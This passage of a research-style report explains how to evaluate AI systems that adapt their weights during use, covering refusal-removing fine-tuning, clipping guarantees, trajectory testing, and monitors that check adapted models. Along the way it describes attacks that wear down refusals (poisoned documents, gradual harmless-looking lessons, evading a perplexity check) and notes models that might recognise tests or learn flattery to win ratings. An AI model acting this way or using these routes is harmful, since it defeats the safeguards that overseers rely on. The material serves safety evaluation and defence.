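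The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the web browser. Neither could help much with cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks and the tuned one did not open the browser in 74% of attempts. A gain in this kind of test can therefore reflect greater willingness, greater ability or both, so testers should separately measure the model with its refusals removed.

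OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the tuned model had not reached High in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

### When the stand-in is a true upper limit

Let W be the product's true worst case and F the worst that any fine-tuning of the same weights could achieve. F is at least as large as W, because someone free to choose any weights could choose the ones the product's learning rule would produce. But testers don't measure F. They do a few training runs and get a result f, which is only a lower bound on F, so f may be above or below W. If W is 40% and f is 70%, f is a valid upper bound on W. If the training run was poor and f is only 30%, the report will understate the danger.

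Experience suggests that f is usually larger than the figure from a prompt search. In Che and colleagues' study, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt search on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models and found less on the other five. Neither comparison involved a product that adapts to each query, so there is no equivalent figure for adapting systems.

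Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their result might fall short of the maximum. Their training sets were fairly small and left out whole skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, and they didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. The result also depends on the number of attempts. By fitting a curve to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

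An adapting system can also train on the very problem its user wants to solve, as TTT-Discover does. Wallace and colleagues trained on one set of challenges and tested on another, and this kind of test measures general skill but leaves out that advantage. It is unclear how much the advantage would matter in capture-the-flag challenges, which give only pass or fail and no gradually improving score to train on. But for problems with a suitable score, a tester should also let the stand-in train on the problem itself.

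The stand-in also has to match the rest of the product. If the product samples 32 adapters and a user can keep the best answer, testing one fine-tuned model with one attempt does not give an upper limit on what the product can do. If the learning rule includes a hypernetwork trained on separate data, the tester needs that network as well as the base model.

The stand-in is nearly useless for comparing models' refusals. It broke the refusals of all 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' tests, so almost any system would fail, including one that makes a single tiny weight update on each prompt. It works best for dangerous abilities. If strong fine-tuning leaves a model well short of a threshold, that is good evidence that every weaker form of adaptation would too. If the tuned model crosses the threshold, the tester has to go back to the settings and inputs that the product allows.

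### Guarantees from clipping

A guarantee works from the opposite direction. It limits how far any adaptation can move the model, so nobody has to find the worst one. The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, w · x. Suppose a score above zero means that the system refuses a certain request, and the base model scores 0.5. That distance from zero is the margin. Suppose also that the input x has length 2, and that the system clips every update, meaning that it shrinks any weight change u longer than 0.1 down to length 0.1. The score then changes by u · x, and

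|u · x| ≤ (length of u) × (length of x) = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

After one update the score is at least 0.3, so the system still refuses. This holds for any adaptation data, including adversarial data, because the calculation doesn't use the data. If the system resets to the base weights after each answer, the guarantee holds for every query.

Without resets, the changes add up. The score is at least 0.1 after two updates, but it could be as low as −0.1 after three, so refusal is no longer guaranteed. The system may well still refuse, because the score only falls that far if all three updates push it in exactly the wrong direction.

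The limit has to apply to the whole adaptation. If one run takes ten gradient steps and the system clips each to 0.1, the weights could move by 1 in total and the score by 2, four times the margin. A developer can instead limit the total distance from the base weights. With a limit of 0.2, the score can't move by more than 0.4 however many updates the system makes, and the guarantee holds without resets. However, the system soon reaches the limit, which restricts what it can learn after that.

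### How far guarantees reach in real networks

Real networks aren't linear, so the guarantee also requires a number L, the most that the score can change per unit of movement in the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for language models, in which the share of unsafe answers can't change by more than L times the distance the weights have moved. But the paper's experiments don't estimate L, which could be very large. If the model always picks its most probable next token, a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change the output, so there may be no useful L. The paper describes the bound as a statement about staying close to the starting model, not as a safety certificate.

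The two tiny networks from the earlier example show how much L matters. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the worst direction changes the balanced network's output by about 0.14 for an input of 1, but it can change the lopsided network's output by 1 or more. Clipping the weight change to 0.1 would therefore protect a margin of 0.5 in the balanced network but not in the lopsided one.

Developers can also remove the part of each update that would directly raise the model's loss on safety examples, a method analysed in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Each update can still raise that loss slightly because the loss surface curves, and the upper limit on this increase grows with the square of the step length. These increases can add up over many steps, so this kind of guarantee also weakens unless the system resets.

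Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, calculate limits on the result of training. Their method keeps a lower and an upper value for every weight, both starting at the initial weight. At each step, it calculates the smallest and largest gradients that any allowed tampering with the data could produce from any weights in the current range, and widens the range to match. The final range contains every set of weights that training could have reached, and a last calculation bounds the worst behaviour within it. If someone can insert any data, the method needs gradient clipping, because one extreme example could otherwise move the weights arbitrarily far. The calculation typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

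The method works on small networks. The largest tests fine-tuned only the last few layers of an eye-scan classifier and of a model that predicts a car's steering angles. For the eye scans, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning with up to about 600 wrong labels in each batch of 6,000. The limits get looser with more layers, wider layers, higher learning rates and longer training. They are loose partly because the method assumes the worst for every weight at once, which no real dataset could cause.

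This method would partly suit test-time training, because a handful of steps gives the ranges little time to widen. But Sosnin and colleagues get their better results by mixing a few suspect examples into large batches of trusted ones, and a system that trains on a user's prompt has no trusted examples to mix in. It would have to rely almost entirely on clipping to keep the ranges narrow.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the base weights before any update. Every point in the region meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. The system can then use any learning rule and any data, and nobody has to analyse the training run. If an update lands outside the region, the system moves the weights back to a nearby point inside it. Because the region is fixed, the guarantee holds after any number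 of updates.

This method comes closest to what an adapting system would need, but it has been tried only on small problems. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech detection, and the sentiment of reviews. For the photographs, they changed only the network's last layer. The calculations become imprecise in deep networks, and the safe range for the early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen. A learning rule that changes only the last layers, as TTT-E2E partly does, might be less affected. None of the tests involved a model that writes long answers, and for such a model it is hard even to state the requirement precisely.

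The guarantee also covers only the average over questions like those in the test set, so a model that meets the requirement could still give a terrible answer to one of them. With 1,000 test questions and 95% confidence, the standard correction for sampling error is 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate of at most 5%, the calculated worst case on the test set would therefore have to be 1.1% or less.

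### Is this just red-teaming?

Red teams try to make AI products misbehave, and much of their skill carries over to searching for the worst adaptation. Any failure they find in the finished product is real.

How well a red team can search for the worst adaptation depends largely on what it has access to. If the developer hands over only the base model, queries alone cannot provide any assurance, as Bakman and colleagues proved. A team with the finished product normally judges the reply to the query it sent, but the adaptation may cause harm on some other question. To find that harm, the team needs to freeze the variant and probe it, and most products would give an outsider no way to do so. The team may also be unable to repeat a failure, because the next attempt uses a new seed and produces a different variant. If it tests only the default settings, it learns little about the other settings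 on sale.

A red team can close most of these gaps if the developer gives it the learning rule, control of the seed and settings, and a switch that stops learning. It would then be doing the nested search, which takes a training run for every attempt. The failures it found still wouldn't establish an upper limit on how bad the adaptation could get. That limit has to come from a guarantee or, less securely, from a strong fine-tuning effort.

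## What changes when updates carry over from one answer to the next?

A transient adapter disappears after each answer, so a tester can always return to the same base model. When updates persist, each answer can depend on all the updates before it, so the tester no longer has a fixed starting point. Clipping limits each update, but the total change it allows grows with the number of updates. A search for the worst single adaptation would have to be repeated from every state the system might have reached.

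A record of a model's updates needs to include their order, because the order can affect the final weights. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and each update moves it halfway to a target. Update A has the target 0 and update B has the target 1. Starting from w = 0, A followed by B gives 0.5, but B followed by A gives 0.25. Zhao and colleagues prove that counts of each kind of update always determine the final state only if every pair of updates gives the same result in either order. Updates that add a fixed amount have this property. Gradient steps generally don't, because each gradient depends on the current weights.

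### Which updates came before each answer?

Zhao and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a record called the Control Map. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator writes a tracing rule that states which completed updates could affect an answer. The evaluator then lists those updates, in order, for every test question under every update plan. Two plans that produce the same list for a question count as the same plan for that question.

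The lists also limit how far the average scores of two plans can differ:

|difference in average score| ≤ (b − a) × s

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores, and s measures how much the update histories differ, from 0 to 1. For two fixed plans tested on the same questions, s is the share of questions on which their histories differ. Where the histories match, the model starts from the same state, goes through the same updates and draws the same random numbers, so those questions add nothing to the gap in scores. Each remaining question can add at most b − a. If two plans have different histories on 30 of 1,000 questions, their accuracy can differ by at most three percentage points. The evaluator can calculate this limit before running the model and skip comparisons that can't show a meaningful difference.

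Zhao and colleagues applied the bound to a model with about 760 million weights that writes to a built-in memory as it reads. It has one chance to write for every 16 tokens. All the updates happen within one prompt, so this is a small-scale version of a system that learns over months. They divided the model's 24 layers into four groups, which write at every chance, every second chance, every fourth and every eighth. There are 24 ways to assign these intervals to the groups, all with the same nominal number of updates.

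The 24 schedules differ in practice only if the prompt is long enough:

| Chances to write before the answer | Schedules that produce different histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 or 3 | 12 |
| 4 or more | 24 |

SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, has such short questions that only one of its 1,954 questions allows four writes. Two schedules that differ only by swapping the fourth-chance and eighth-chance groups therefore have the same history on all the other questions, and their accuracy can differ by at most 1/1,954, or about 0.05 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues checked six such swaps and found no difference in accuracy. This agrees with the bound but is a weak test of it, since only one answer could have changed.

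Short test prompts may give an adapting system almost nothing to learn from. No question in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, is long enough to distinguish all 24 update schedules, but 5,141 of the 5,153 questions in LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, are. If an evaluator compares two schedules on PIQA and finds no difference, the questions may be too short to reveal one.

With long prompts, the same 24 schedules gave very different results. The model's accuracy at finding one planted item in a long text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% on 6,000 questions. Sampling error on each figure is about half a point, so chance explains little of the gap. The schedules all had the same update count, so a report that gave only that count would have hidden the difference. Frequent writing helped in the earliest and latest groups of layers and hurt in the middle ones. Zhao and colleagues tested one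 model on one task here and don't claim that the pattern holds elsewhere.

The bound fails if the tracing rule leaves out a route by which updates reach the answer. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated system and 1,000 questions. In one version, the recorded histories differ on 10 questions, so accuracy should differ by at most one point. But a hidden cache that the record omits changes the answers to another 50, and accuracy actually differs by six points. For some of their own experiments, Zhao and colleagues recorded each call to the editing software but not the steps inside it, and they say they can't rule out missing routes. In a commercial product, saved notes and cached text are obvious candidates for missing routes.

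The bound also doesn't limit the score difference when every history is different, because s is then 1. This will usually be the case for a service that learns separately from each user, so the bound can show that a comparison is uninformative but can't show that such a system is safe.

### Learning, later recall and side effects

Suppose an update teaches a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Zhao and colleagues would test the model for acquisition, retention and locality. Acquisition is whether the model gives the new answer right after the update, including when the question is reworded. Retention is whether it still does so after later updates. Locality is whether its other answers, such as those about other landmarks in Paris, stay the same. A method has to pass all three tests.

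They ran these tests on six LoRA settings, using a set of invented facts called CounterFact. In each test, the model learned four facts in a row. All six settings passed on acquisition, and none passed on retention or locality. For four of them, the detailed results were:

| Model | New facts that took hold | Of those, kept to the end | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, current version | 81% | 1% | 37 points |
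| Pythia-410M, saved at training step 100,000 | 39% | 0% | 38 points |
| GPT-2 Large | 8% | 90% | 53 points |
| GPT-2 XL | 5% | 71% | 42 points |

The other two models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, kept none of the facts they had learned. One lost 31 points on neighbouring facts and the other lost 38, when the limit was five.

The settings failed on retention for different reasons. The Pythia, Qwen and Llama models learned facts and then overwrote them. The GPT-2 models learned fewer than 10% of the facts, and the rule required at least 20%. They still passed the acquisition test because it only required the updates to raise the probability of the new answer. An evaluator who reports that a system "learned" something should therefore say how strong the test was.

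These are small models trained in one way, and other learning rules did better. ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that insert new facts by calculating a change to chosen layers. ROME inserts one fact at a time, while MEMIT can insert many at once. ROME passed on acquisition and retention in all 13 configurations that Zhao and colleagues tried, but none met the locality standard. MEMIT passed all three tests on a fresh set of 160 groups of CounterFact questions, and a third method, AlphaEdit, also passed on CounterFact after sequences of eight edits.

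A pass on one set of questions says little about the next, though. Zhao and colleagues kept the model (GPT-2 XL) and the settings of both methods fixed and changed the question set. Accuracy lost on facts that should have stayed the same was:

| Question set | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
| zsRE | 31.3 points | 23.8 points |
| WikiRecent | 43.4 points | 41.4 points |
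| WikiData-CounterFact | 69.7 points | 53.8 points |

MEMIT did less damage than ROME on CounterFact and more on zsRE and WikiData-CounterFact. CounterFact had ten side-effect questions for each edit, while the other sets had two of a different kind, so the results don't show whether the facts or the questions caused the difference. Either way, a developer who chose MEMIT because of its CounterFact result would have been misled about how it performed on the other sets.

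Even in a careful comparison, differences in update order can make side effects seem to depend on how many updates came before the question. This pattern appeared in data from Zhao and colleagues, where runs with different numbers of earlier updates had also received their updates in different orders. When they compared only runs with the same complete order, all 1,600 pairs ended with identical weights and side-effect scores.

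Zhao and colleagues tested facts, but the same three tests can also be used for safety. The side-effect questions should include harmful requests that the model refuses, because an update about contracts or cooking shouldn't change those refusals. If the model learns from a poisoned document, a poor retention score is better, because a harmful lesson does less damage if the next ten updates erase it.

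### Comparing with the version in service

Researchers usually test sequential learning by training on one block of material after another and retesting every block at each stage. In *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (2026), for example, a language model learns to use software tools from four blocks of examples, and the scores fill a four-by-four table. A common summary of such a table is backward transfer:

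backward transfer = average over earlier blocks of (final score − score just after learning that block)

Negative backward transfer means that the model forgot. But backward transfer compares the final score on each block with the score just after training on that block, so it can miss a loss that occurred during the training itself. Suppose the model in service scores 0.53 on motorway merging, then 0.30 after an update that includes merging examples, and still 0.30 at the end. Backward transfer is zero, even though the new version is much worse than the one it would replace.

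In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two driving planners, programs that choose a car's path from the positions of the objects around it, each on seven groups of scenes recorded in real traffic, one group after another. For the weaker planner, all 12 runs ended with lower scores in simulated driving than the planner in service. Backward transfer, which measures how later training affects scores on earlier groups, showed no detectable effect over these runs because the loss was already there, on average, when the planner had just finished learning each group. Tests without simulation were also misleading, since six of the 12 runs looked better than the original planner when measured by distance from the recorded human paths.

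For the stronger planner, the order of the groups mattered far more than the random seed. Its score in simulated driving, from 0 to 1, was 0.823 before any update. After all seven updates it was:

| Kind of update | Original order | Original order, new seed | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
| Adapter | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 |
| Adapter, also trained on stored examples from earlier groups | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 |

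One update caused most of the adapter version's decline. In the main run, its score averaged about 0.79 over the first six stages and fell to 0.318 at the seventh. A tester who stopped after six updates would have seen little wrong. The final version failed 28 of the 48 test scenes that the original planner had handled acceptably.

The main results come from only 56 test scenes, and Li and colleagues simulated the stream of updates from old logs instead of following cars on the road. The planners also have only a few million weights. But the paper's main rule, to judge each update against the version it would replace, should carry over to any system with persistent updates. For safety, it makes sense to also compare each update with the version that evaluators originally approved. If each update lowers the refusal rate by half a percentage point, every change will look harmless compared with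 the previous version, but after 40 updates the rate will have fallen by 20 points.

### Testing whole trajectories

A fixed sequence of training blocks is still a simple case. A chatbot that learns from its users may go through millions of different sequences, and its own answers influence what users say next. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing adaptation trajectories, the paths a system can take as it learns.

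One product can combine all three levels of continual learning: within a conversation, through an external store and through changed weights. The store and the weights can be updated separately for each user or centrally for everyone. Central updates give the evaluator one sequence of changes to follow, but a bad update reaches every user. Separate updates limit the harm to one user, but the evaluator has a different sequence to follow for each user.

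At every level, the system has a state, which includes its weights, its stored notes and the current conversation. After each exchange, the state changes depending on the input, the answer and the feedback. Evaluators can't learn much by inspecting the state directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tracking a short profile of abilities and tendencies, such as planning skill and refusal rate.

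The profile can change in ways nobody intended. In one case from ordinary training, OpenAI rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality and it began to mention goblins more often. An attacker could also change the profile on purpose, for example with a long series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons that gradually weaken refusals.

The first part of their proposal is a sandbox, a test environment where copies of the system go through long series of interactions in parallel. Evaluators can script the inputs, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose its own next task. The sandbox also supplies feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. At intervals, it pauses learning and measures the profile. How often it pauses matters, because a model that learns tasks in sequence can lose an old skill as a new task begins and then recover it. Tests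 run only between tasks would miss the drop. If the system chooses its own tasks, evaluators must also consider that it may recognise the test and behave differently.

The second part is a monitor that forecasts how a system will change. Each sandbox run provides training examples that pair the system's state and its next interactions with the profile that evaluators measured later. A separate model learns from these examples to predict, for instance, whether a user's copy will fall below a required refusal rate within the next 50 sessions. It should also report the uncertainty of its forecasts and warn when a trajectory becomes hard to predict. A developer could then intervene before harm occurs, in addition to checking each answer in live use.

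### Tiny differences that grow

Forecasting works only if similar systems with similar experiences stay similar. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that many simple processes lack this property. Suppose a system's state is a number between 0 and 1, and each update doubles it and drops any whole number in front of the decimal point. Two copies start almost equal:

| Updates so far | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
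|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Second copy | 0.201 | 0.608 | 0.864 | 0.912 |

After nine updates, the copies have nothing in common, even though the rule is fully known and involves no chance. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten updates, because the error doubles with each update and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Weather forecasts have the same problem.

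Pacchiardi and colleagues think weight updates could behave like this, because the loss of a large network contains features that other research associates with chaotic motion. They don't measure this in a language model, but evaluators could test for it now. They would take two copies of a system, give one of them a single extra document, put both through the same 1,000 updates and compare their refusals every 100 updates. A control pair with identical histories would show how far copies drift apart through numerical noise alone.

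### End states that a sample never finds

The opposite problem arises when trajectories settle down, but in more than one place. Take a model with a single weight w and the update

w_new = 1.5w − 0.5w³

This is a gradient step on a loss with two equally low points, at w = 1 and w = −1. A weight that starts between 0 and 1 moves up toward 1, and one that starts between −1 and 0 moves down toward −1. From 0.2, for example, successive updates take the weight to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94. Suppose a model near 1 refuses dangerous requests and a model near −1 complies.

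If every user in the sandbox starts the system with the weight at 0.2, every trajectory ends safely, and even a million runs would never reach the other end state. But if one unusual document pushes the weight from 0.2 to −0.1, eight ordinary updates then take it to −0.998. The document causes only a small part of the total change, and the damage persists long after the document is gone. An attacker would look for such a document.

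Both problems are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. If two copies drift apart, the system is sensitive, and if one trajectory ends somewhere new, the system has another end state. Ruling out either problem requires a claim about every state the system could reach, and no number of runs without the problem can establish that.

Clean runs do support a weaker claim. The sampling rule for adapted variants also works for trajectories, so 300 clean trajectories drawn at random from real use indicate a rate of bad endings below about 1% over the same length of time. This requires no assumption about chaos or end states. But simulated users may differ from real ones, attackers don't choose their inputs at random, and a test of 100 sessions doesn't show how the model will behave in the thousandth.

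### Designing systems that can be forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that developers can choose learning rules that avoid these problems, and they suggest several designs.

One design uses a contractive update rule, which brings any two copies of a model closer together whenever they receive the same update. For example, a rule might move a weight halfway to a target each time. Two copies that start at 0.1 and 0.9 and then get the same ten updates end less than 0.001 apart, so copies with the same experiences can't settle in different places. But the halving also erases what the model has learned, leaving less than 0.1% of an update's effect after ten more updates. A slower rule that closes 1% of the gap each time keeps 37% of an update's effect after 100 more, but it takes far longer to recover from a bad update. Systems that are easy to forecast because their rule is contractive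 will therefore tend to do badly on the retention test.

A system that looks for novelty will visit more of its possible states during testing. This helps evaluators find hidden end states but makes small differences more likely to grow. A system that avoids surprises is steadier but more likely to get stuck.

Developers can also limit how much experience a system accumulates, so that it never learns for longer than evaluators can reliably forecast. For example, they could reset the weights every week. A transient adapter is the extreme case, because it is reset after every answer.

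The last suggestion is a circuit breaker, which pauses learning or undoes it when a monitor raises an alarm. The forum post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* also treats the ability to roll back an update as one of the properties that matter most for safety. An update is harder to undo when others have followed it. In the example with two targets, suppose B was the bad update and took the weight from 0 to 0.5, and A then took it to 0.25. Subtracting the 0.5 that B added gives −0.25, but a model that had received only A would be at 0. The developer has to go back to a snapshot saved before B and run A again.

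To avoid this difficulty, the post favors keeping as much as possible of what an agent learns in plain text, which people can read, edit and delete. It acknowledges that weights will store some lessons more efficiently. Text memory would remove much of the problem this kind of testing addresses, but a system that keeps notes can still drift because old notes influence new ones.

### Are ordinary online-learning tests enough?

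Machine-learning researchers have spent decades studying systems that learn from a stream of data, so evaluators may not need anything new. They could run a standard set of tests after every update and withdraw any update that fails. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a similar proposal for medical devices.

The doubters are largely right about central updates. If a company updates one model for all its customers once a week, each update is in effect a new release, and the company can test it as one. *ContinualDrive* does much the same for driving planners. Evaluators only need to add the right reference version, simulated use as well as recorded answers, and more than one order of updates.

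Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing after every step is impossible when updates differ between users. It would at least take a great deal of computing. If a million users each had one update a day, and each update were tested on 1,000 questions at two seconds of processor time per question, the tests alone would keep about 23,000 processors running day and night. A set of 20 questions would need fewer than 500 processors but would catch only large failures.

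Online accuracy, a standard measure that scores a model on the next few examples in the stream, can be misleading. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier that ignores the images can score very well, because neighbouring examples tend to share a label. If labels come in runs of ten, a program that always repeats the last label is right 90% of the time. Similarly, a chatbot that learned to flatter a user who likes flattery could score well on that user's next few ratings while getting worse at everything else.

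Even with perfect tests after every update, a developer would not know that a customer's copy, still acceptable today, is a few sessions away from a state that is hard to leave. This is the strongest reason to want forecasts, but it applies only if such states exist in real systems.

### Which parts exist?

Evaluators can already use the Control Map's method. Zhao and colleagues applied it to models of up to about three billion weights and sequences of at most eight edits. Nobody has shown that it stays practical for a service with thousands of updates, where listing every relevant update for every answer would take far more logging. Only their WikiRecent study tested whether results carry over with every part of the test fixed in advance. In that study, MEMIT learned the new facts better than ROME, as predicted, but both failed on side effects.

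There are also tests of whether systems improve with experience. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents Continual Learning Bench, in which an agent repeatedly queries unfamiliar databases and then has to cope when their structure changes. Plans for later versions include longer tasks and systems that learn by updating their weights. These tests measure ability, and a system could do well on them while its refusals gradually weaken.

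The sandbox is still mostly a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues say a few existing benchmarks cover in-context and storage-based learning in narrow settings, and ask evaluators to build on those. They cite one example of forecasting, a statistical model by Eric Bigelow and colleagues (2025) that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its prompt. They give no example of a working monitor for changing weights.

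Nobody knows how often real learning rules produce growing differences or hidden end states, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say that only experiments can settle it. They recommend starting with today's chatbots and agents, which already learn through long conversations and stored notes. That would give evaluators practice and some early evidence, but behaviour that is stable when a model learns from its prompt may not be stable when its weights change. Testing this will require running the sandbox on a system with persistent updates, and language models that learn this way from each user still exist only in research.

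## What can be checked on each adapted model before it answers?

Testing a sample of variants before release shows how often the learning rule goes wrong, but not whether the variant about to answer a particular customer is a bad one. The provider can check that variant after the learning rule has run and before the model replies. The check has to be quick and automatic because the customer is waiting.

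### Comparing the model before and after its update

Antonelli and colleagues built a check in which the provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each paired with a reply that complies. After each run of the learning rule, the system measures whether the update made those replies more likely.

The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model that gives every token of a reply a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10 on it, and one that gives every token 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. For each pair, the system subtracts the perplexity after the update from the perplexity before it. It then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops:

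d = (mean drop) / (standard deviation of the drops)

Suppose perplexity falls by 3, 5, 4 and 8 on four pairs. The mean fall is 5, the standard deviation is 2.2 and d is 2.3. If it instead falls by 3 and 4 on two pairs and rises by 5 and 1 on the other two, the mean fall is 0.25, the standard deviation is 4.1 and d is 0.06. So d is large when an update consistently makes harmful replies more likely, and small when it makes some more likely and others less likely, with no consistent direction. The system blocks the variant if d exceeds a limit, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 for the four models in the experiment.

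The check needs only the two sets of weights, so the provider doesn't have to inspect the customer's data. Two other experiments by the same researchers support looking at the weights. When they put five harmful examples in the prompt without training on them, about 11% of harmful requests drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries, averaged over seven models. After five gradient steps on the same kind of examples, the figure was 95%. Training on examples from one category, such as cybercrime, also made models comply with requests from nearly every other category, which suggests that the private questions don't have to match an attacker's topic.

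Antonelli and colleagues tested the check on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, training LoRA adapters for five steps on a few supplied examples. The hostile examples came from AdvBench and the set of requests about weapons and drugs, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca and a collection of mathematics problems. They set each model's limit using half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The check caught every hostile request, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%.

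The test half had only 49 hostile and 50 harmless requests per model, so a 2% false alarm rate means one false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 9%. The private questions came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that borrows some of its requests from AdvBench, so the AdvBench cases may have been easier to catch. But the check also caught all the weapons and drugs cases, which came from a separate source.

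The experiment covered one kind of adaptation. It left out models that train only on the user's request, although that also made some small models less safe, and Bakman and colleagues' altered models, which become unsafe after a harmless update. Antonelli and colleagues say an informed attacker could probably evade the check, and they leave stronger versions to future work.

The check also takes time, and probably more computation than the update itself. The system scores the 100 harmful pairs and another 100 school mathematics questions with answers the base model wrote. The mathematics questions show how much the update changed the model in general, though the blocking rule doesn't use them. The provider can store the base model's scores, but the variant still has to process 200 short texts, while the update took only 25 training passes over short examples.

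### What 2% means at ten million queries a day

If one request in 100,000 is hostile, the hypothetical service with ten million queries a day receives 100 hostile requests a day. If the check catches all of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it raises about 200,000 false alarms a day. Only one alarm in 2,000 is then real, and there are too many alarms for any team to review.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. The provider would need to run about 300,000 harmless requests without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. That would take about 420 processor-hours at five seconds per adaptation, which a large company could afford.

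A high false-alarm rate is more tolerable if the response to an alarm is mild. The system can discard the adapter and answer with the base model, so a customer with a harmless request loses only the benefit of adaptation. If the provider instead suspended the customer's account at every alarm, 200,000 people a day would wrongly lose access. Falling back to the base model works less well for systems like TTT-E2E, whose starting weights are designed to be updated before use.

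### Watching a system that keeps adapting

When updates persist, the provider can also track the system's error rate over time. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, do this for classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Their classifiers keep updating on new inputs without being given the correct answers. Updating often helps when the inputs change, for example when a camera becomes noisy, but the model can also collapse and put every input in the same category.

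The monitor raises an alarm when the average error since deployment is clearly above the error before deployment plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points. Because the monitor checks again after every batch, false alarms can accumulate. Over 100 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy system has a 99.4% chance of triggering at least one. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use a confidence sequence, a lower limit on the error that holds at all times at once with a chosen probability. They limit the chance that a healthy system ever triggers an alarm to 20%. This guarantee holds for any learning rule and any change in the inputs, provided that the inputs arrive independently and the error measure has an upper limit.

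That version needs correct answers to compute the error. To do without them, the monitor counts the cases on which the model is uncertain, meaning that its top category gets a low probability. For right-or-wrong errors, and ignoring sampling error, the rule is:

error now ≥ (share of uncertain cases now) − (share of original cases that were uncertain but right)

Suppose the model was wrong on 12% of the original cases, and was uncertain but right on 15%. If it is now uncertain on 40% of cases, the rule gives an error rate of at least 25%. That is above the 17% threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.

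The rule can raise a false alarm if the new inputs make the model less confident but its answers stay correct. If the model were uncertain but right on 30% of the new cases and confident but wrong on 2%, the actual error would still be 12%. Schirmer and colleagues state the assumption that excludes this, and it held in nearly all their experiments. But checking it in use would require the correct answers, which the monitor is meant to work without.

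The threshold for counting a case as uncertain also has to change as the model does. One common learning rule, Tent, trains the model to be more certain, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would count fewer uncertain cases even if the model made just as many errors. Schirmer and colleagues reset the threshold after each update, using 1,000 stored examples with known answers.

In their experiments, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on heavily distorted photographs, for all the learning rules they tried. It raised no alarm on undistorted photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. When they deliberately made a classifier collapse by using a very high learning rate, the monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's uncertainty. It failed with learning rules that change only the last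 layer, because these made uncertainty a poor guide to errors. For those rules, the distance between an input and the nearest typical example of a category worked better as a signal.

An average over the whole history reacts slowly to a late failure. If a system has a 10% error rate for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 60%, the average takes another 112 steps to pass 15%. If the jump came after ten steps, it would take two. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences, and suggest allowing more false alarms to detect failures sooner.

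This monitor tracks a stream of answers. With transient adapters, it could show that variants are getting worse on average, but it couldn't stop one bad variant from replying. Uncertainty may also be an unreliable signal for language models, because a model can give a harmful answer with complete confidence.

### Skipping an update or undoing it

A system can refuse to learn from unsuitable data, instead of judging the adapted model afterwards. A small example is *StableSleep* (Arasu and Jahangiri, 2025), which adapts a sleep-stage classifier to each patient. The classifier assigns each 30-second window of brain signals, recorded from a single pair of electrodes, to one of five sleep stages. While in use, it adjusts a few normalisation settings to make its own predictions more certain.

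This can reinforce mistakes, so the system tracks a moving average of entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, and skips the update when the average is too high or too low. If all five stages get 20%, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If one stage gets 96% and the others 1% each, it is 0.22. Very high values suggest a useless signal, perhaps from a loose electrode, and very low values suggest overconfidence.

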